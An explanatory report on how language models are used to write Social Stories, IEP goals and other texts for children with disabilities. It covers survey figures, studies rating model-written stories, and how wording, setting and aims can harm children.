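# Texts written by language models for children with disabilities: errors, harmful content and how they are checked

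## What these texts are and why mistakes in them matter

Teachers, therapists and parents now use large language models to write texts for children with disabilities. A large language model ("model" for short) is a program trained on a large amount of text that writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or part of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The adult types instructions and information, called a prompt, and gets back a text such as a story about going to the dentist, a goal for the coming school year or a hospital letter rewritten in shorter sentences.

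Such a text can fail in ways that have little to do with grammar. A story may use commanding language or frighten a child, and even a well-written one may teach her something she would be better off not learning. A school plan may contain an invented test score, or advice that changes with the pupil's race or sex. A leaflet may get a medical fact wrong, and a simplified page may leave out an essential condition. Researchers have mostly studied these failures by rating the texts, and few have followed the children who read them.

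### The kinds of text

Six kinds come up again and again. The examples below show the usual form, and none comes from a real child's file.

A Social Story is a short, personal text that explains a situation to an autistic child. Carol Gray devised the form and set rules for the kinds of sentences it may contain.

> On Friday my class has a fire drill. The bell is loud, and it stops after a few minutes.
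> I can put on my headphones when I hear it.

Parents as well as teachers write Social Stories. *AutiHero* (2025) presents a system for parents to create personalized social narratives, a broader category that includes Social Stories.

In the US, an individualized education program (IEP) is a legally binding plan of goals and services for one pupil with a disability. The law requires the plan to fit that pupil. Each goal states what the pupil will be able to do within a year and how the school will measure it.

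> By May, after reading a second-grade passage, Leo will answer four out of five "who" and "where" questions.
> His teacher will check this on three separate days.

A behaviour intervention plan is a written plan for how adults will prevent and respond to a pupil's difficult behaviour.

> When Amina pushes her worksheet away, the adult offers a break card before repeating the request.
> If she shouts, staff give her space and keep their voices low.

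Clinics and parents also use models for health information. A leaflet for a family might contain this:

> The new epilepsy medicine can make your son sleepy in the first weeks.
> Do not stop it suddenly. Ring the clinic first.

Therapy exercises are often home practice that a therapist sends with the child.

> Put the toy seal, seahorse and salmon in a bag. Take turns pulling one out and saying its name.
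> Stop after five minutes, or sooner if she is tired.

Easy Read is text in short sentences, usually with pictures, made for people with intellectual disabilities.

> You are going to have a blood test.
> A nurse will put a small needle in your arm. It may hurt a bit.

Requests for such texts can be simple. A speech therapist told The Baltimore Banner that she had asked ChatGPT for activities that a 4-year-old autistic child who loves animals might enjoy, and for a list of "S" words and pictures for a child who struggled with the sound. Even a word list can contain mistakes. If it included "sugar", for example, the child would be practising "sh" instead of "s".

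### How a model produces them

A language model takes the prompt and computes, for every word-piece in its vocabulary, how likely that piece is to come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the text is finished. Suppose a teacher has asked for a story about the fire drill, and the text so far ends with "When the bell rings, I". The model might give "can" a probability of 60%, "will" 35% and "must" 5%. Most products pick partly at random, roughly in proportion to these probabilities, so the same prompt gives different texts, and about one story in twenty would tell the child what she *must* do. A teacher who tries the prompt only twice will probably not see such a story. Likely sentences are often true, because much of the training text is true, but the model can also produce likely sentences that have no basis in the prompt. For example, education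 plans usually give a reading score near the top, so even if the teacher typed no score, the model may write "reads 42 words per minute" in the same confident tone as the pupil's name. Companies train their models further to follow instructions and to flag missing information, and many products can search the web or read a file that the teacher uploads. These measures make invention rarer but don't rule it out. Education Week (2025) listed fabricated studies and misrepresented findings among the known hazards of using AI for IEPs.

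Much therefore depends on what the adult types. Education Week (2024) quoted a school district's assistive-technology specialist, whose sample request to MagicSchool, an AI product for schools, was one line asking for a reading goal on vowels and consonants. The tool made the goal measurable, but the request contained nothing about the pupil, so anything the goal assumed about her was a guess based on a typical child. *Developing Quality IEP Goals in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Yuan and Hart Barnett, 2026) instead recommends ways of prompting ChatGPT for goals that fit one pupil's strengths and needs, and works through the case of an autistic first-grader. Fuller prompts can conflict with privacy advice, however, since teachers are also told to keep anything that could identify a child out of these tools. A teacher can easily leave out the name, but a rare diagnosis, a small town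 and a recent hospital stay could also identify the child, and omitting them may remove information the plan needed to take into account.

### Why these readers are more exposed

Some autistic children, and some children with language or intellectual disabilities, take words literally. Most people understand "Mum will be back in a minute" to mean that she will be back soon, but a child who takes it literally may expect her within sixty seconds and feel that a promise has been broken if she takes longer. Such phrases are common in ordinary prose, which makes up most of the text that language models are trained on.

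A child may also have no way to object. Most ten-year-olds who read that their yellow school bus is blue will point out the mistake. But a child who speaks little, or who has learned that what adults read aloud is right, may say nothing and then refuse to put on her coat. The adult can easily attribute the refusal to her disability when it was a reasonable response to an error in the text. Complaints are the easiest way to find errors in any text, but in such cases they are missing or hard to recognize.

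Repetition makes mistakes in these texts more harmful. A family may read a Social Story every evening in the week before a hospital visit, and home practice in speech therapy can run for months. A mistake that would do little damage in a newspaper, where people read it once, becomes part of what the child expects to happen.

The safeguard against these mistakes is an adult, who usually writes the prompt, reads the result and decides whether to use it. Two teachers at a California middle school described that role in NPR's *Overworked and understaffed*, published in May 2026. Mary Acebu has set up chatbots for her school that draft IEP goals and worksheets, and she double-checks everything they produce. Her colleague Paul Stone, a newer and more sceptical user, has used AI to produce plain summaries of complicated data for parents at IEP meetings, and he also checks everything. Both turned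 to AI because they were short of time. Acebu used to need about 45 minutes to write three or four goals for one pupil. Some special education teachers spend as many as eight hours a week on behaviour plans, progress reports and other documents, according to Education Week. A thorough check uses up some of the time the model saves, so the safeguard is weakest for the busiest teachers, who have the most reason to use the model.

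Mistakes can also harm a child in two ways, depending on who uses the text. When the child reads it herself, as with a Social Story or an Easy Read page, the words can confuse her, scare her or leave her with a false belief about what will happen. Other texts are never shown to the child, but harm her when an adult acts on them. If a pupil keeps leaving her seat because she is in pain, a behaviour plan that tells staff to ignore her does harm however kindly it is worded. A goal set too low can hold a pupil back for a year, because adults teach towards it. A parent who follows a leaflet with a wrong instruction about medicine may do serious harm within hours. Therapy exercises can do harm in both ways, since the parent follows the instructions and the child practises the words.

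The distinction affects what counts as evidence. A specialist can judge whether a Social Story sounds frightening, but only the child's reaction shows whether it frightened her. To evaluate a behaviour plan, a researcher would have to find out whether staff followed it and what then happened to the pupil, which a rating of the prose can't show. The two kinds of text also get different amounts of scrutiny. Several people, including the parents, normally see an IEP before it takes effect. When a parent generates a story at home, no other adult may read it.

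### How common the practice is

The best-known figures come from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports the Center's online surveys of 806 teachers of grades 6 to 12, 1,018 parents and 1,030 high-school students, conducted from June to August 2025. The Center set quotas and weighted the answers to match the country. The teachers included 275 licensed special education teachers, 57% of whom had used AI to help with IEPs or 504 plans in the 2024-25 school year. A year earlier, the figure was 39% of 378 such teachers. A 504 plan, named after a section of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, sets out accommodations for a pupil with a disability who typically has no IEP.

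Part of that rise may come from changes in the survey questions. In 2024 the Center asked whether teachers had used "ChatGPT or another generative AI platform" to help develop or inform IEPs. In 2025 it asked about "AI" in general, which could include older software, and it added 504 plans. Adding 504 plans probably made little difference, because half the 2025 sample saw a version that mentioned only IEPs and gave similar answers. The broader word "AI" is harder to rule out as a cause. Sampling error is a smaller concern. If these were simple random samples, the 18-point rise would have a margin of error of about eight points either way. Use almost certainly grew, though perhaps by less than 18 points. In Disability Scoop's *Concerns Raised As Teachers Increasingly Use AI To Write IEPs*, James Basham, a special education researcher at the University of Kansas, said he suspected the true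 level was even higher.

Teachers could report several uses, and those who used AI for the plans at all reported a little over two on average.

| What special education teachers used AI for, 2024-25 | Share of the 275 |
|---|---|
| Finding trends in a pupil's progress, to help set goals | 31% |
| Summarizing a plan | 30% |
| Choosing specific accommodations | 28% |
| Writing only the narrative part of a plan | 21% |
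| Writing a plan in full | 15% |

These tasks carry different risks. A poor summary of a plan misleads its readers but doesn't change the plan. More than a quarter of these teachers had used a model to choose accommodations, and in that case its output can determine what help the pupil gets.

NPR described the 15% in the last row as teachers who had been relying entirely on AI to develop IEPs. *Hand in Hand* describes them more narrowly, as teachers who used AI "to write an IEP and/or 504 plan in full", a share that was up from 8% the year before. That 15% could include both teachers who have a model draft a whole plan and then spend an hour correcting it and teachers who paste the draft in unread. Laird and colleagues give no count of either. The share is also small, about 41 people. Ariana Aboulafia, who wrote the Center's separate brief on IEPs, gave a similar warning about the survey's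 numbers in Government Technology's *AI Gains Ground in Special Ed, Raising Legal and Ethical Concerns*, saying that many teachers may use AI only for the narrative or to think of accommodations.

All these percentages are shares of teachers. A teacher who tried AI on one plan counts the same as one who used it on thirty, so the percentages can't show how many of the more than 8 million US pupils with IEPs have a plan that a model helped to write. The survey also left out teachers below grade 6, where many Social Stories and early speech exercises are used, and did not record model versions. Its figures on training give some indication of how well teachers are prepared to catch mistakes. Across all 806 teachers, 48% had received some training on AI from their school or district. Only 22% said that the training covered general risks such as bias and inaccuracy, and 17% said that it covered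 how to monitor and check AI systems.

Of 336 parents whose child had an IEP or 504 plan, 64% thought it was a good idea for teachers to use AI in this work, as did 63% of 394 students with such plans.

The Educating All Learners Alliance's *Prioritizing Students with Disabilities in AI Policy* (2026) still cited the 57% figure as evidence that AI had become central to teaching these pupils. Newer polls cover school staff in general. TPT, an online marketplace for teaching materials, polled 11,500 teachers, administrators and support staff around the world for its 2026 report. According to THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026), 58% used generative AI regularly or occasionally and another 22% had tried it once or twice. Local accounts from special education, such as Peetz Stephens's *How AI Tools Halved This District's IEP Prep Time* (2026), suggest that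 the practice has continued to spread, but they don't give a national rate.

There is less evidence on therapists. *Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Ethical Considerations Among Speech-Language Pathologists in 2025* surveyed 227 speech-language pathologists in Ohio, who reported using AI often and for many tasks. They were evenly split on whether AI could match the work of an average clinician. *Acceptance and Use of Generative AI in Clinical Rehabilitation* (Clancy, Pletcher and colleagues, 2025) found that US rehabilitation professionals who used generative AI used it mainly for administration rather than direct patient care. This survey was not specific to children.

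Parents also go to the models directly. *Generative AI use and social disparities in pediatric rehabilitation* (Şimşek and Güneş, 2026) reports a survey of 204 parents in Türkiye, conducted in October and November 2025. All had a child with a speech or language disorder, and 28.4% had asked some version of ChatGPT about the child's condition or therapy. The researchers recruited online and warn that the true share is probably lower. Parents whose children attended therapy had higher odds of using ChatGPT than parents whose children never had, although the estimates are very imprecise. Many of these children therefore have a parent who gets advice from both a therapist and a model. Şimşek and Güneş also cite an earlier study of AI answers about children's health, in which clinical experts found inaccuracies in more than a quarter of the answers, while most parents trusted the answers and thought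 them helpful.

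## How models write Social Stories, and where the wording goes wrong

Social Stories are the easiest of these texts to check for bad wording, because Carol Gray published rules for writing them. *SS-GEN* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2024) turned those rules into a checklist and used it to grade stories by GPT-4o and several smaller models. GPT-4o nearly always sounded kind, but it often gave the child too many instructions. In two later studies, specialists rated stories by other models and reached almost opposite conclusions about their quality.

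### Gray's rules and the reasons for them

A Social Story has a title and an introduction that make the topic clear, a body that adds detail, and a conclusion that restates the main point. Children who use these stories can find it hard to see how the parts of a text belong together, so the writer has to make the connections obvious. Feng and colleagues score structure from 1 to 5 and mark every other rule on their checklist yes or no.

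Gray also limits how much of a story may tell the child what to do. A descriptive sentence says what happens, or what people think and why ("The bell is loud so that everyone can hear it"). A coaching sentence suggests what the child might do ("I can put on my headphones"). Gray (2018), in *Social Stories 10.2*, requires at least two descriptive sentences for each coaching sentence:

> descriptive sentences ÷ coaching sentences ≥ 2

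If a story has no coaching sentence, the author divides by 1. It is easy to forget that sentences about how adults will help, such as "My teacher will hold the door for me", also count as coaching. The ratio follows from Gray's view of what the stories are for. She thinks adults often misjudge the reasons for an autistic child's behavior, and that accurate information about the situation will help both adult and child more than correction. A list of instructions contains very little of that information.

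A Social Story may use "I", "he", "she" or "they", but never "you". Feng and colleagues say this is because "you" is too direct. Gray, Timmins and Faherty (2021), in *Social Stories 10.3 Criteria*, add that sentences with "you" can carry the author's assumptions or sound judgmental. For example, "You get cross when you lose" is an adult's guess about what a child feels, and it sounds like criticism.

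Feng and colleagues rule out the first person when a story mentions bad behaviour, to protect the child's dignity and self-esteem. A child who reads "I hit my friends" every evening for a week repeatedly describes herself as someone who hits. "Sometimes children hit when they are angry" gives the same information without accusing her.

The tone has to be positive and patient throughout, especially where the story describes the behaviour adults hope to see. The wording should also be literally true, because autistic children often take words at face value. Gray and colleagues allow a metaphor if the child already understands it, but only someone who knows the child can judge that.

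Finally, the author should choose exact and comfortable words, especially verbs. "The nurse will take my temperature" could suggest that the nurse will remove something, so "The nurse will measure how warm I am" is safer. Feng and colleagues also tell authors to avoid "must", "shouldn't" and "supposed to", since these can set off strong feelings. A child who reads that she *must* sit still, and then can't, has failed at something even if nobody says anything to her.

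Gray has raised the required ratio of descriptive to coaching sentences since version 10.2, which Feng and colleagues used. Version 10.3 raised the minimum from two to three and allowed only one sentence that coaches the child. *Social Stories 10.4 Criteria* (Gray, Faherty and colleagues, 2023) raised the minimum again, to four, though the title now counts as a descriptive sentence. A story with eight descriptive and four coaching sentences just passes under version 10.2 but fails under version 10.4, where its ratio is 9 ÷ 4, or 2.25. None of the studies below applied the newer limit, so their pass rates reflect a more lenient standard than Gray's current one.

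The checklist also leaves out the parts of Gray's method that can't be judged from the text of a single story. The author is supposed to find out how the child sees the situation before choosing a topic, and at least half of the stories a child receives should praise something she already does well. Feng and colleagues gave their models a title and asked for a story, so the models had no information about the child's view of the situation or the stories she had already read.

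### A worked example

The following story is an invented one that breaks most of the rules.

> **Waiting for the swing**
> 1. Our playground has two swings.
> 2. Lots of children like them, so sometimes both are busy.
> 3. I push people when I want a turn.
> 4. You must wait in the line.
> 5. You shouldn't shout.
> 6. Keep an eye on the swings.
> 7. It will be my turn in a second.
> 8. I will wait nicely every time.

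Sentences 1, 2, 3 and 7 describe, while sentences 4, 5, 6 and 8 tell the child what to do. These commands are counted as coaching sentences because every sentence needs a category, although strictly speaking a coaching sentence guides gently and a bare command doesn't qualify. The ratio of describing to coaching sentences is therefore 4 ÷ 4 = 1, half the minimum of 2.

The wording has other faults. In sentence 3, the child accuses herself. Sentences 4 and 5 combine "you" with "must" and "shouldn't". Sentence 6 is an idiom that could alarm a child who takes it literally. Sentence 7 is untrue. Sentence 8 is a promise no child could keep. For this reason, the Greenwich Community Directory, a London borough's guide to local services, advises authors to write "I will try" instead of "I will". The story also has no conclusion and doesn't explain what the line is for.

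The quickest repair is to delete sentences 5 and 6. That leaves four descriptive and two coaching sentences, so the story now passes on the ratio, and it is still a bad story. Sentence 3 even helps it pass, because "I push people" counts as description. A proper repair takes more work:

> **Waiting for a swing**
> 1. Our playground has two swings.
> 2. Many children like them, so sometimes there is a child on each swing.
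> 3. Children who want a turn stand in a line by the fence.
> 4. When a child gets off, the first child in the line gets on.
> 5. This can take a few minutes, and sometimes the bell rings first.
> 6. I can try to stand in the line and watch the swings.
> 7. The line helps everyone know whose turn is next.

Only sentence 6 is a coaching sentence, so the ratio of describing to coaching sentences is 6 ÷ 1 = 6, or 7 if the title is counted. The story no longer mentions pushing. If the adult thinks it needs to, it could include "Sometimes children push when they are tired of waiting."

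To repair the story, whoever wrote sentences 3 and 5 had to know where the line forms and that the bell can cut it short. A model would generate both details even without information about the playground. If the story puts the line by the fence but it forms by the climbing frame, a child who follows the story exactly will stand alone and never get a turn.

### How often models keep the rules

Feng and colleagues used GPT-4o to write thousands of Social Stories for training small, cheap models. They started from 179 stories in 14 chapters of a book by Gray. GPT-4o first explained what each chapter was about, then proposed new themes from eight examples at a time, four from Gray and four that it had already generated. It wrote a list of titles for each theme. It then wrote a story for each title from a prompt that included the rules and four of Gray's complete stories.

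In the final filtering step, the team added a new theme or title only if it didn't overlap too much with an existing one. Human reviewers then removed stories that addressed the child as "you" or used words likely to make the child anxious. They kept 74.3% of the material after screening and correction, which left 5,085 stories on 57 themes, averaging about 280 words each. So roughly a quarter of GPT-4o's output was unusable, even though the prompt contained the rules and four good examples, which is more help than most parents would give a model.

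A smaller test in 2024 shows which rules the models had trouble following. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o write new stories from the titles of 100 of Gray's stories, then checked the results against the checklist themselves.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| At least two descriptive sentences per coaching sentence | 56% | 59% |
| No "you" | 90% | 94% |
| No first person for bad behaviour | 91% | 93% |
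| Positive, patient tone | 97% | 98% |
| Literal, accurate expression | 91% | 90% |
| Exact words, no "must" or "shouldn't" | 95% | 92% |

On structure, GPT-4o's marks averaged between 83% and 87% of the maximum, but both models broke the ratio in about two stories out of five. The newer model did only three points better, and with 100 stories that gap could easily be chance.

One likely reason is that a model can reproduce a warm tone from a few examples, while the ratio depends on a count across the whole story. A model generating one word at a time doesn't keep that count unless prompted. Tone is also easier than the ratio for an adult to check. A tired teacher will notice a harsh sentence, but she is unlikely to sort twenty friendly sentences into two groups and calculate the ratio.

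Feng and colleagues were not very concerned about the 59%, saying that the failing stories weren't bossy or disrespectful and that simple changes would fix them. This is fair for the ratio alone, since deleting a coaching sentence or two is often enough. But an editor has to know the rule exists, and the researchers didn't test whether parents or teachers would notice the problem or how long the repairs would take. The other failures also matter more than one would expect from their small percentages. One story in ten contained something unclear or not literally accurate, and correcting that may take knowledge of the place and people involved.

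If 41% of stories broke the ratio, a strict filter should have discarded at least that many, yet the team discarded only about 26% of what GPT-4o wrote for the full collection. People may have corrected some stories by hand, since the researchers describe this step as screening and refinement. Some stories with too many instructions may also have stayed in. The collection used new titles, so its stories may have been better, although I would expect GPT-4o to write better stories on familiar topics from a published book that could have been in its training data.

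The researchers trained the small models on this collection. Before training, they gave the models a one-sentence request for a clear, positive and supportive story of 200 to 300 words, without any of Gray's specific rules. Three psychology students, trained by the team to use the checklist, then rated 50 stories from each of four models. Only 10% of the stories from the untrained 7-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 1.1 Instruct followed all the rules on perspective, tone, accuracy and vocabulary, compared with 83.3% from the trained version. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 6% to 80% with training. Scores for structure also rose, from 3.89 to 4.90 out of 5 for the larger model and from 3.28 to 4.83 for the smaller one.

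The 10% figure is a useful warning because the prompt resembles what a parent might type. But it applies to small models from 2024, and a single "you" was enough to fail a story. The gain from training is large and suggests that a school could run a decent story writer on its own computer without sending a child's details to a company. Automatic scores also rose, with the smallest Gemma going from about 9 to 51 on BLEU-4, which here measured word overlap with GPT-4o's own stories. This mostly shows that Gemma had learned to write like GPT-4o.

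On the ratio, the trained models scored slightly lower than the untrained ones, with 86.7% against 93.3% in the larger size and 83.3% against 90% in the smaller. I doubt that a tiny model with a one-sentence prompt, which failed nearly everything else, was really more than 30 points better than GPT-4o on this rule. The two tests used different titles and raters, and I suspect the raters mattered more. For example, "Taking turns makes the game fun for everyone" is both a description of a feeling and an instruction to the child. A strict rater and a lenient one could disagree about a whole story because of a few such sentences.

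GPT-4 also graded stories by the same four models. Its scores correlated only moderately with the students' scores (0.34 to 0.54, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

### Two later studies that disagree

*Artificial Intelligence Versus Pre-Service Teachers* (2026), by Aksoy, Öztürk and colleagues, compared Social Stories written by trainee teachers with stories generated by ChatGPT. Eleven trainee special education teachers in Türkiye, who had taken a course that covered Social Stories, each wrote one story. Each then drew a new topic, such as apologizing or asking for help, and had ChatGPT write the text and DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, make the pictures. The trainees had received two training sessions on prompts, but the researchers did not let them edit the results. Four experts who had done research on autism and Social Stories scored all 22 stories against 12 yes-or-no criteria,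 without being told which stories ChatGPT had written.

The trainees scored higher than ChatGPT on nine criteria, most clearly on literal wording, the sentence ratio and safe pictures. ChatGPT scored higher only on having a clear introduction, middle and conclusion. The two tied on having at least three sentences and on not making decisions for the child. The trainees' sentence ratios weren't especially good, but ChatGPT's were much worse. Its stories also used overly complex sentences, and one trainee complained that it had misread her topic and written far too much.

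The trainees in Aksoy and colleagues' study most likely used GPT-3.5, which was about three years old when the paper appeared. The researchers say that they worked before later updates "e.g., ChatGPT 4.0" and mention relying on a free application. Their ethics approval dates from 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, at first only to paying ChatGPT users. The use of GPT-3.5 fits the poor ratio, since GPT-3.5 Turbo had failed to follow the same rule in Feng and colleagues' study.

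In *AI-Assisted Social Story Intervention for Special Education*, Enkhjargal, Lalwani and Salam (2026) report much better ratings. They built AdaptED Stories, a web application for teachers and therapists, with advice from practitioners in the United Arab Emirates. The teacher or therapist enters a title, a situation, an age group and a length, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025, drafts the story. The teacher or therapist then edits and approves the text before GPT-4o draws a picture for each scene. The application can also adapt a story to one pupil's profile and show the pupil as a cartoon character.

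Two behaviour therapists rated 21 stories from the system on five statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Their mean ratings were 4.90 for coherence, empathy and grammar, 4.83 for describing instead of instructing, and 4.69 for relevance to the title and situation. The pictures scored between 4.76 and 4.95.

The therapists' comments are more informative than the averages. A story called "Talking to Elders" was pleasant and well written but left out the behaviour it was meant to teach, such as speaking politely or listening. A story about playing with a younger sibling contained the phrases "no bite" and "no hit". The therapist who flagged them thought they drew the child's attention to the unwanted behaviour without telling her what to do instead. The application may have encouraged such clipped phrases, because its shortest setting for adapted stories limits each sentence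 to five words.

The most worrying comment was about the picture in "Barbershop Visit", where the people behind the child seemed to be laughing at him. The picture followed the text, which said that lots of people were there, "chatting and laughing". An adult reading that line would assume that the customers were enjoying each other's company, but the picture put the child in the middle of them. The therapist suggested showing people sitting calmly instead. The sentence could also be changed to "People talk to each other while they wait."

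A story like this can easily go unnoticed in a mean of 4.90. Two therapists rated 21 stories, which gives 42 scores, and the mean would be the same if one score had been the lowest mark and all the others had been 5. The pictures, including the barbershop, averaged 4.90 for suitability for autistic children.

The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| | Aksoy and colleagues | Enkhjargal and colleagues |
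|---|---|---|
| Text model | ChatGPT, probably GPT-3.5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Prompt | Written by each trainee | Fixed template that the application fills in |
| Raters | Four Social Story researchers | Two behaviour therapists |
| Scoring | 12 criteria, yes or no | Five statements, 1 to 5 |
| Human-written stories for comparison | 11 | None |
| Editing before rating | Forbidden | Not reported |

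The newer model probably helped, especially in making the sentences fluent and simple. The template probably helped too, because it specifies plain language, reassurance and sentences of about six to ten words, which addresses the complaint that ChatGPT's sentences were too complex. But the template doesn't specify a sentence ratio or forbid "you" or "must", so if Gemini followed those rules, it did so without instructions.

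I suspect the scoring accounts for more of the gap than the model does. Aksoy's experts judged whether descriptive sentences were at least twice as common as coaching sentences, while the therapists rated how far they agreed that a story explained the situation "rather than mainly giving instructions". A story with equal numbers of each could get a 4 or a 5 on that statement and still fail the ratio. Feng and colleagues had similarly found that stories failing the ratio didn't feel bossy. Scoring one set of stories both ways would settle the question with little work, but nobody has done it yet.

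Raters also disagree about what a good story is. In a separate usability test of AdaptED Stories, one lead therapist wanted a clearer problem and solution in some of the generated stories, because she usually includes a solution in her own. Gray's latest rules allow at most one sentence that coaches the child, so adding a solution could make a story worse by Gray's standard. Another practitioner liked the line "it was fun shopping in Carrefour!" The line assumes that the child enjoys supermarkets, but she may need the story because she finds them unbearable.

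Readers may rate a story differently depending on who they are told wrote it. Zaklas and Gazit, in *The Experience of Using Social Stories Created by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), showed AI-written stories to 227 female teachers and therapists in Israel, and told some of them that a professional had written the story. The participants rated how acceptable, practical and understandable the story was on a scale of 1 to 6. For a story meant to reduce unwanted behaviour, the mean rating was 4.79 when it was attributed to a professional and 4.39 when it was labelled as AI-written. For a story meant to encourage good behaviour, the mean was slightly higher with the AI label, at 4.72 against 4.57. The paper doesn't name the model.

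This study included no stories written by people, but other researchers can easily misread it. Aksoy and colleagues cite it as showing that people preferred "human-authored" stories for reducing challenging behaviour, and the abstract of Zaklas's thesis, *The Experience of using social stories created by Artificial Intelligence*, refers to "professional-created stories". The result doesn't show whether people or models write better, but it does show why Aksoy and colleagues were right to hide who had written each story. Even so, their experts may have recognized some of the DALL·E pictures.

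Neither study establishes how well the models of late 2026 write Social Stories. Newer models follow long lists of instructions more reliably. They would probably keep to the ratio most of the time if the prompt gave it and told them to count their sentences before answering, but a parent who has never heard of the ratio won't ask for it.

### Stories set in the wrong place

A story can follow every rule about sentences and still not match the child's life. Seven practitioners in the United Arab Emirates tried AdaptED Stories with invented pupils. They gave the new text 4.57 out of 5 and the pictures 4.14, and rated the application highly for ease of use. But one said of a classroom scene, "This looks like something from a school in the US, not the UAE." The practitioners asked for local buildings, classmates who looked more Arab, and clothes such as the abaya and the kandora, the long robes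 that many women and men wear there.

The details in the pictures matter for literal accuracy as well as representation. One practitioner said she had made stories showing parents in particular clothes because that was how her pupil understood things. A child who recognizes a situation by its details may not recognize her own in a picture with the wrong clothes or the wrong chair. The pictures also showed generic facial expressions, while one child may show happiness by clapping and another with a slight smile. Some mistakes were unrelated to culture. A supermarket story moved outdoors in its second scene, and in a story about playing with friends at a new school, the main character stood in the middle of the room while two other children played.

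The text can also carry customs that are foreign to the child's family. Aksoy and colleagues mention a 2024 paper by Danish and AlShammari in which AI-supported stories seemed to help autistic pupils but raised concerns about cultural mismatch because they were based on Western norms. A story that teaches a child to shake hands with every visitor, or to look an older relative in the eye, will get her into trouble in some families.

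The stories in AdaptED's library show how such norms can spread. Feng's team in China had GPT-4o write several thousand imitations of a book by Gray, an American. Enkhjargal and colleagues then loaded 200 of these stories into AdaptED, an application for schools and clinics in the Gulf. People in China screened the stories for wording, but checking for "you" and "must" won't catch a custom that is out of place in Abu Dhabi.

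Language adds to the difficulty. Practitioners wanted Arabic versions of the stories because some of their pupils understand Arabic better than English. In the Turkish study, one trainee thought she would have got better pictures if her English had been good enough to describe what she wanted. The low marks for pictures may therefore partly reflect the trainees' English.

Enkhjargal and colleagues propose adding clothing, familiar objects and settings to each pupil's profile, and letting adults upload reference photographs. They admit that this would take up some of the time the application is supposed to save, and that image models may have been trained on too few pictures of some regions to draw them well. Their study also can't show which details matter most to the children, because none took part. *AutiHero*, by contrast, was tried with families. One of the practitioners had once made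 a story for a pupil who disliked noisy malls. She spent a whole day at a mall photographing the café, his friends and his teachers, then printed the pictures and put the story together. AdaptED would have produced a picture of a mall in minutes, but not of the one she photographed.

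## Harm from well-written stories: unsuitable aims and worried children

A story can follow every rule about wording, put the swings in the right place and still harm the child who reads it. Suppose a teacher asks a model for a Social Story because a pupil flaps her hands while the class listens to a book. The model might write something like this invented example:

> **Listening on the carpet**
> 1. After lunch, my class sits on the blue carpet.
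> 2. Ms Park reads a book and shows us the pictures.
> 3. Some children move their hands when they are excited.
> 4. Moving hands can make it hard for the children behind to see.
> 5. I can try to rest my hands in my lap.
> 6. Then everyone can see the pictures.

Only sentence 5 coaches the child, so the story meets even Gray's strictest version of the ratio. It has no "you" or "must", and the tone is kind. But hand-flapping is a form of stimming, the repeated movements or sounds that many autistic people use to calm or express themselves. If the girl flaps because the room is loud, the story teaches her to give up something that helps her, while the room stays loud. The fault is in the teacher's request, but good writing makes the harm worse because a clear, friendly story is more likely to get her to stop.

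Other stories have a suitable aim but contain a sentence that upsets a particular child. The sentence may be accurate, gentle and comforting to most children, so a person checking the wording would have no reason to change it.

### How AutiHero builds a story

*AutiHero* provides the fullest record of what parents ask for. In this study, South Korean researchers built a story generator and lent it to families. A parent first registers photographs and short descriptions of the child, familiar people and places, and the child's interests. For each story, the parent picks an interest and types a target behaviour, such as taking turns. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, classifies the behaviour under relationships, social rules or healthy habits and fills in a template for that type.

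Each story leads up to a difficult moment and asks the child to choose what she would do from two or three options, only one of which counts as desirable in the template. In the researchers' example, a girl called Alex can suggest taking turns with a toy fire truck or insist on driving it first. If she suggests taking turns, her friend smiles and the story ends well. If she insists, he gets upset, someone tells her how to put things right, and she does so and reaches the same happy ending. The team added the branches because the experts they interviewed said that autistic children need to rehearse a situation before they can use what they have learned.

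The software then checks the draft for metaphors and for how well it fits the child's interests and surroundings, and has GPT-4o rewrite it until it passes. It simplifies any page that would be hard for an American fifth-grader. GPT-4.1 translates the story into Korean, and an image model draws the child and her friends in coloured pencil. The process takes about three minutes. The software does not check the behaviour that the parent typed.

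The templates can also make an unsuitable aim more persuasive, because they require the last sentence to name a benefit that the child got from the target behaviour. If a father types "not wiggling fingers", GPT-4o has to come up with a benefit of keeping the fingers still, even if there is none.

Some of the lessons come from AutiHero's templates. In the relationship template, one of the undesirable options must be to avoid the situation, such as by walking away to play alone. That may be the best choice for a child who finds a noisy game unbearable, yet the story will show it going wrong and encourage rejoining the group. In the healthy-habits template, the sample consequence of a bad choice is that "Mom scolds" the child, who looks nervous. AutiHero doesn't claim to follow Gray's rules. Its stories are all in the third person, so they comply with her ban on using the first person for bad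 behaviour, but the character who misbehaves still has the reader's name and face.

### What parents asked for

Sixteen parents used AutiHero for two weeks, each with an autistic child aged 7 to 12 who could follow a short illustrated story. Only two of the children were girls. The paper doesn't date the study, but it can't have taken place much before April 2025, when GPT-4.1 came out. The parents made 218 stories, between 6 and 26 each, and the families read about four a day.

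Parents changed the title or text of 58 stories (27%). The edits they described fixed wording, such as stiff dialogue or phrases that don't belong in a children's book. This editing offers little protection against an unsuitable aim, because the parent who reviews the story also chose its aim and will naturally check whether the story teaches it.

Eighteen of the stories, or 8%, were about stimming, and most of these guided the child to regulate it. Fourteen, from seven families, dealt with stimming in public. One of them, "Clapping at the Right Time", taught a child to clap at suitable moments such as celebrations. The other four came from two families. One of these was about not wiggling one's fingers while reading, and was called "Studying Calmly with Pinkfong" after a cartoon character the child loved.

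The first story leaves the child free to clap at other times and spares the people around him a sudden noise. The second is meant to stop finger-wiggling, which is silent and may even help a child concentrate on the page. Nobody can say without knowing the child whether stopping it helps him study or only makes him look as if he is studying.

Three more stories discouraged children from dwelling on a favourite subject, such as monsters that their friends didn't want to hear about. But most requests were for ordinary stories, such as ones about washing hands, keeping quiet in a library and crossing the road on a green light. Half of the parents made stories that encouraged the child to say what he wanted or felt.

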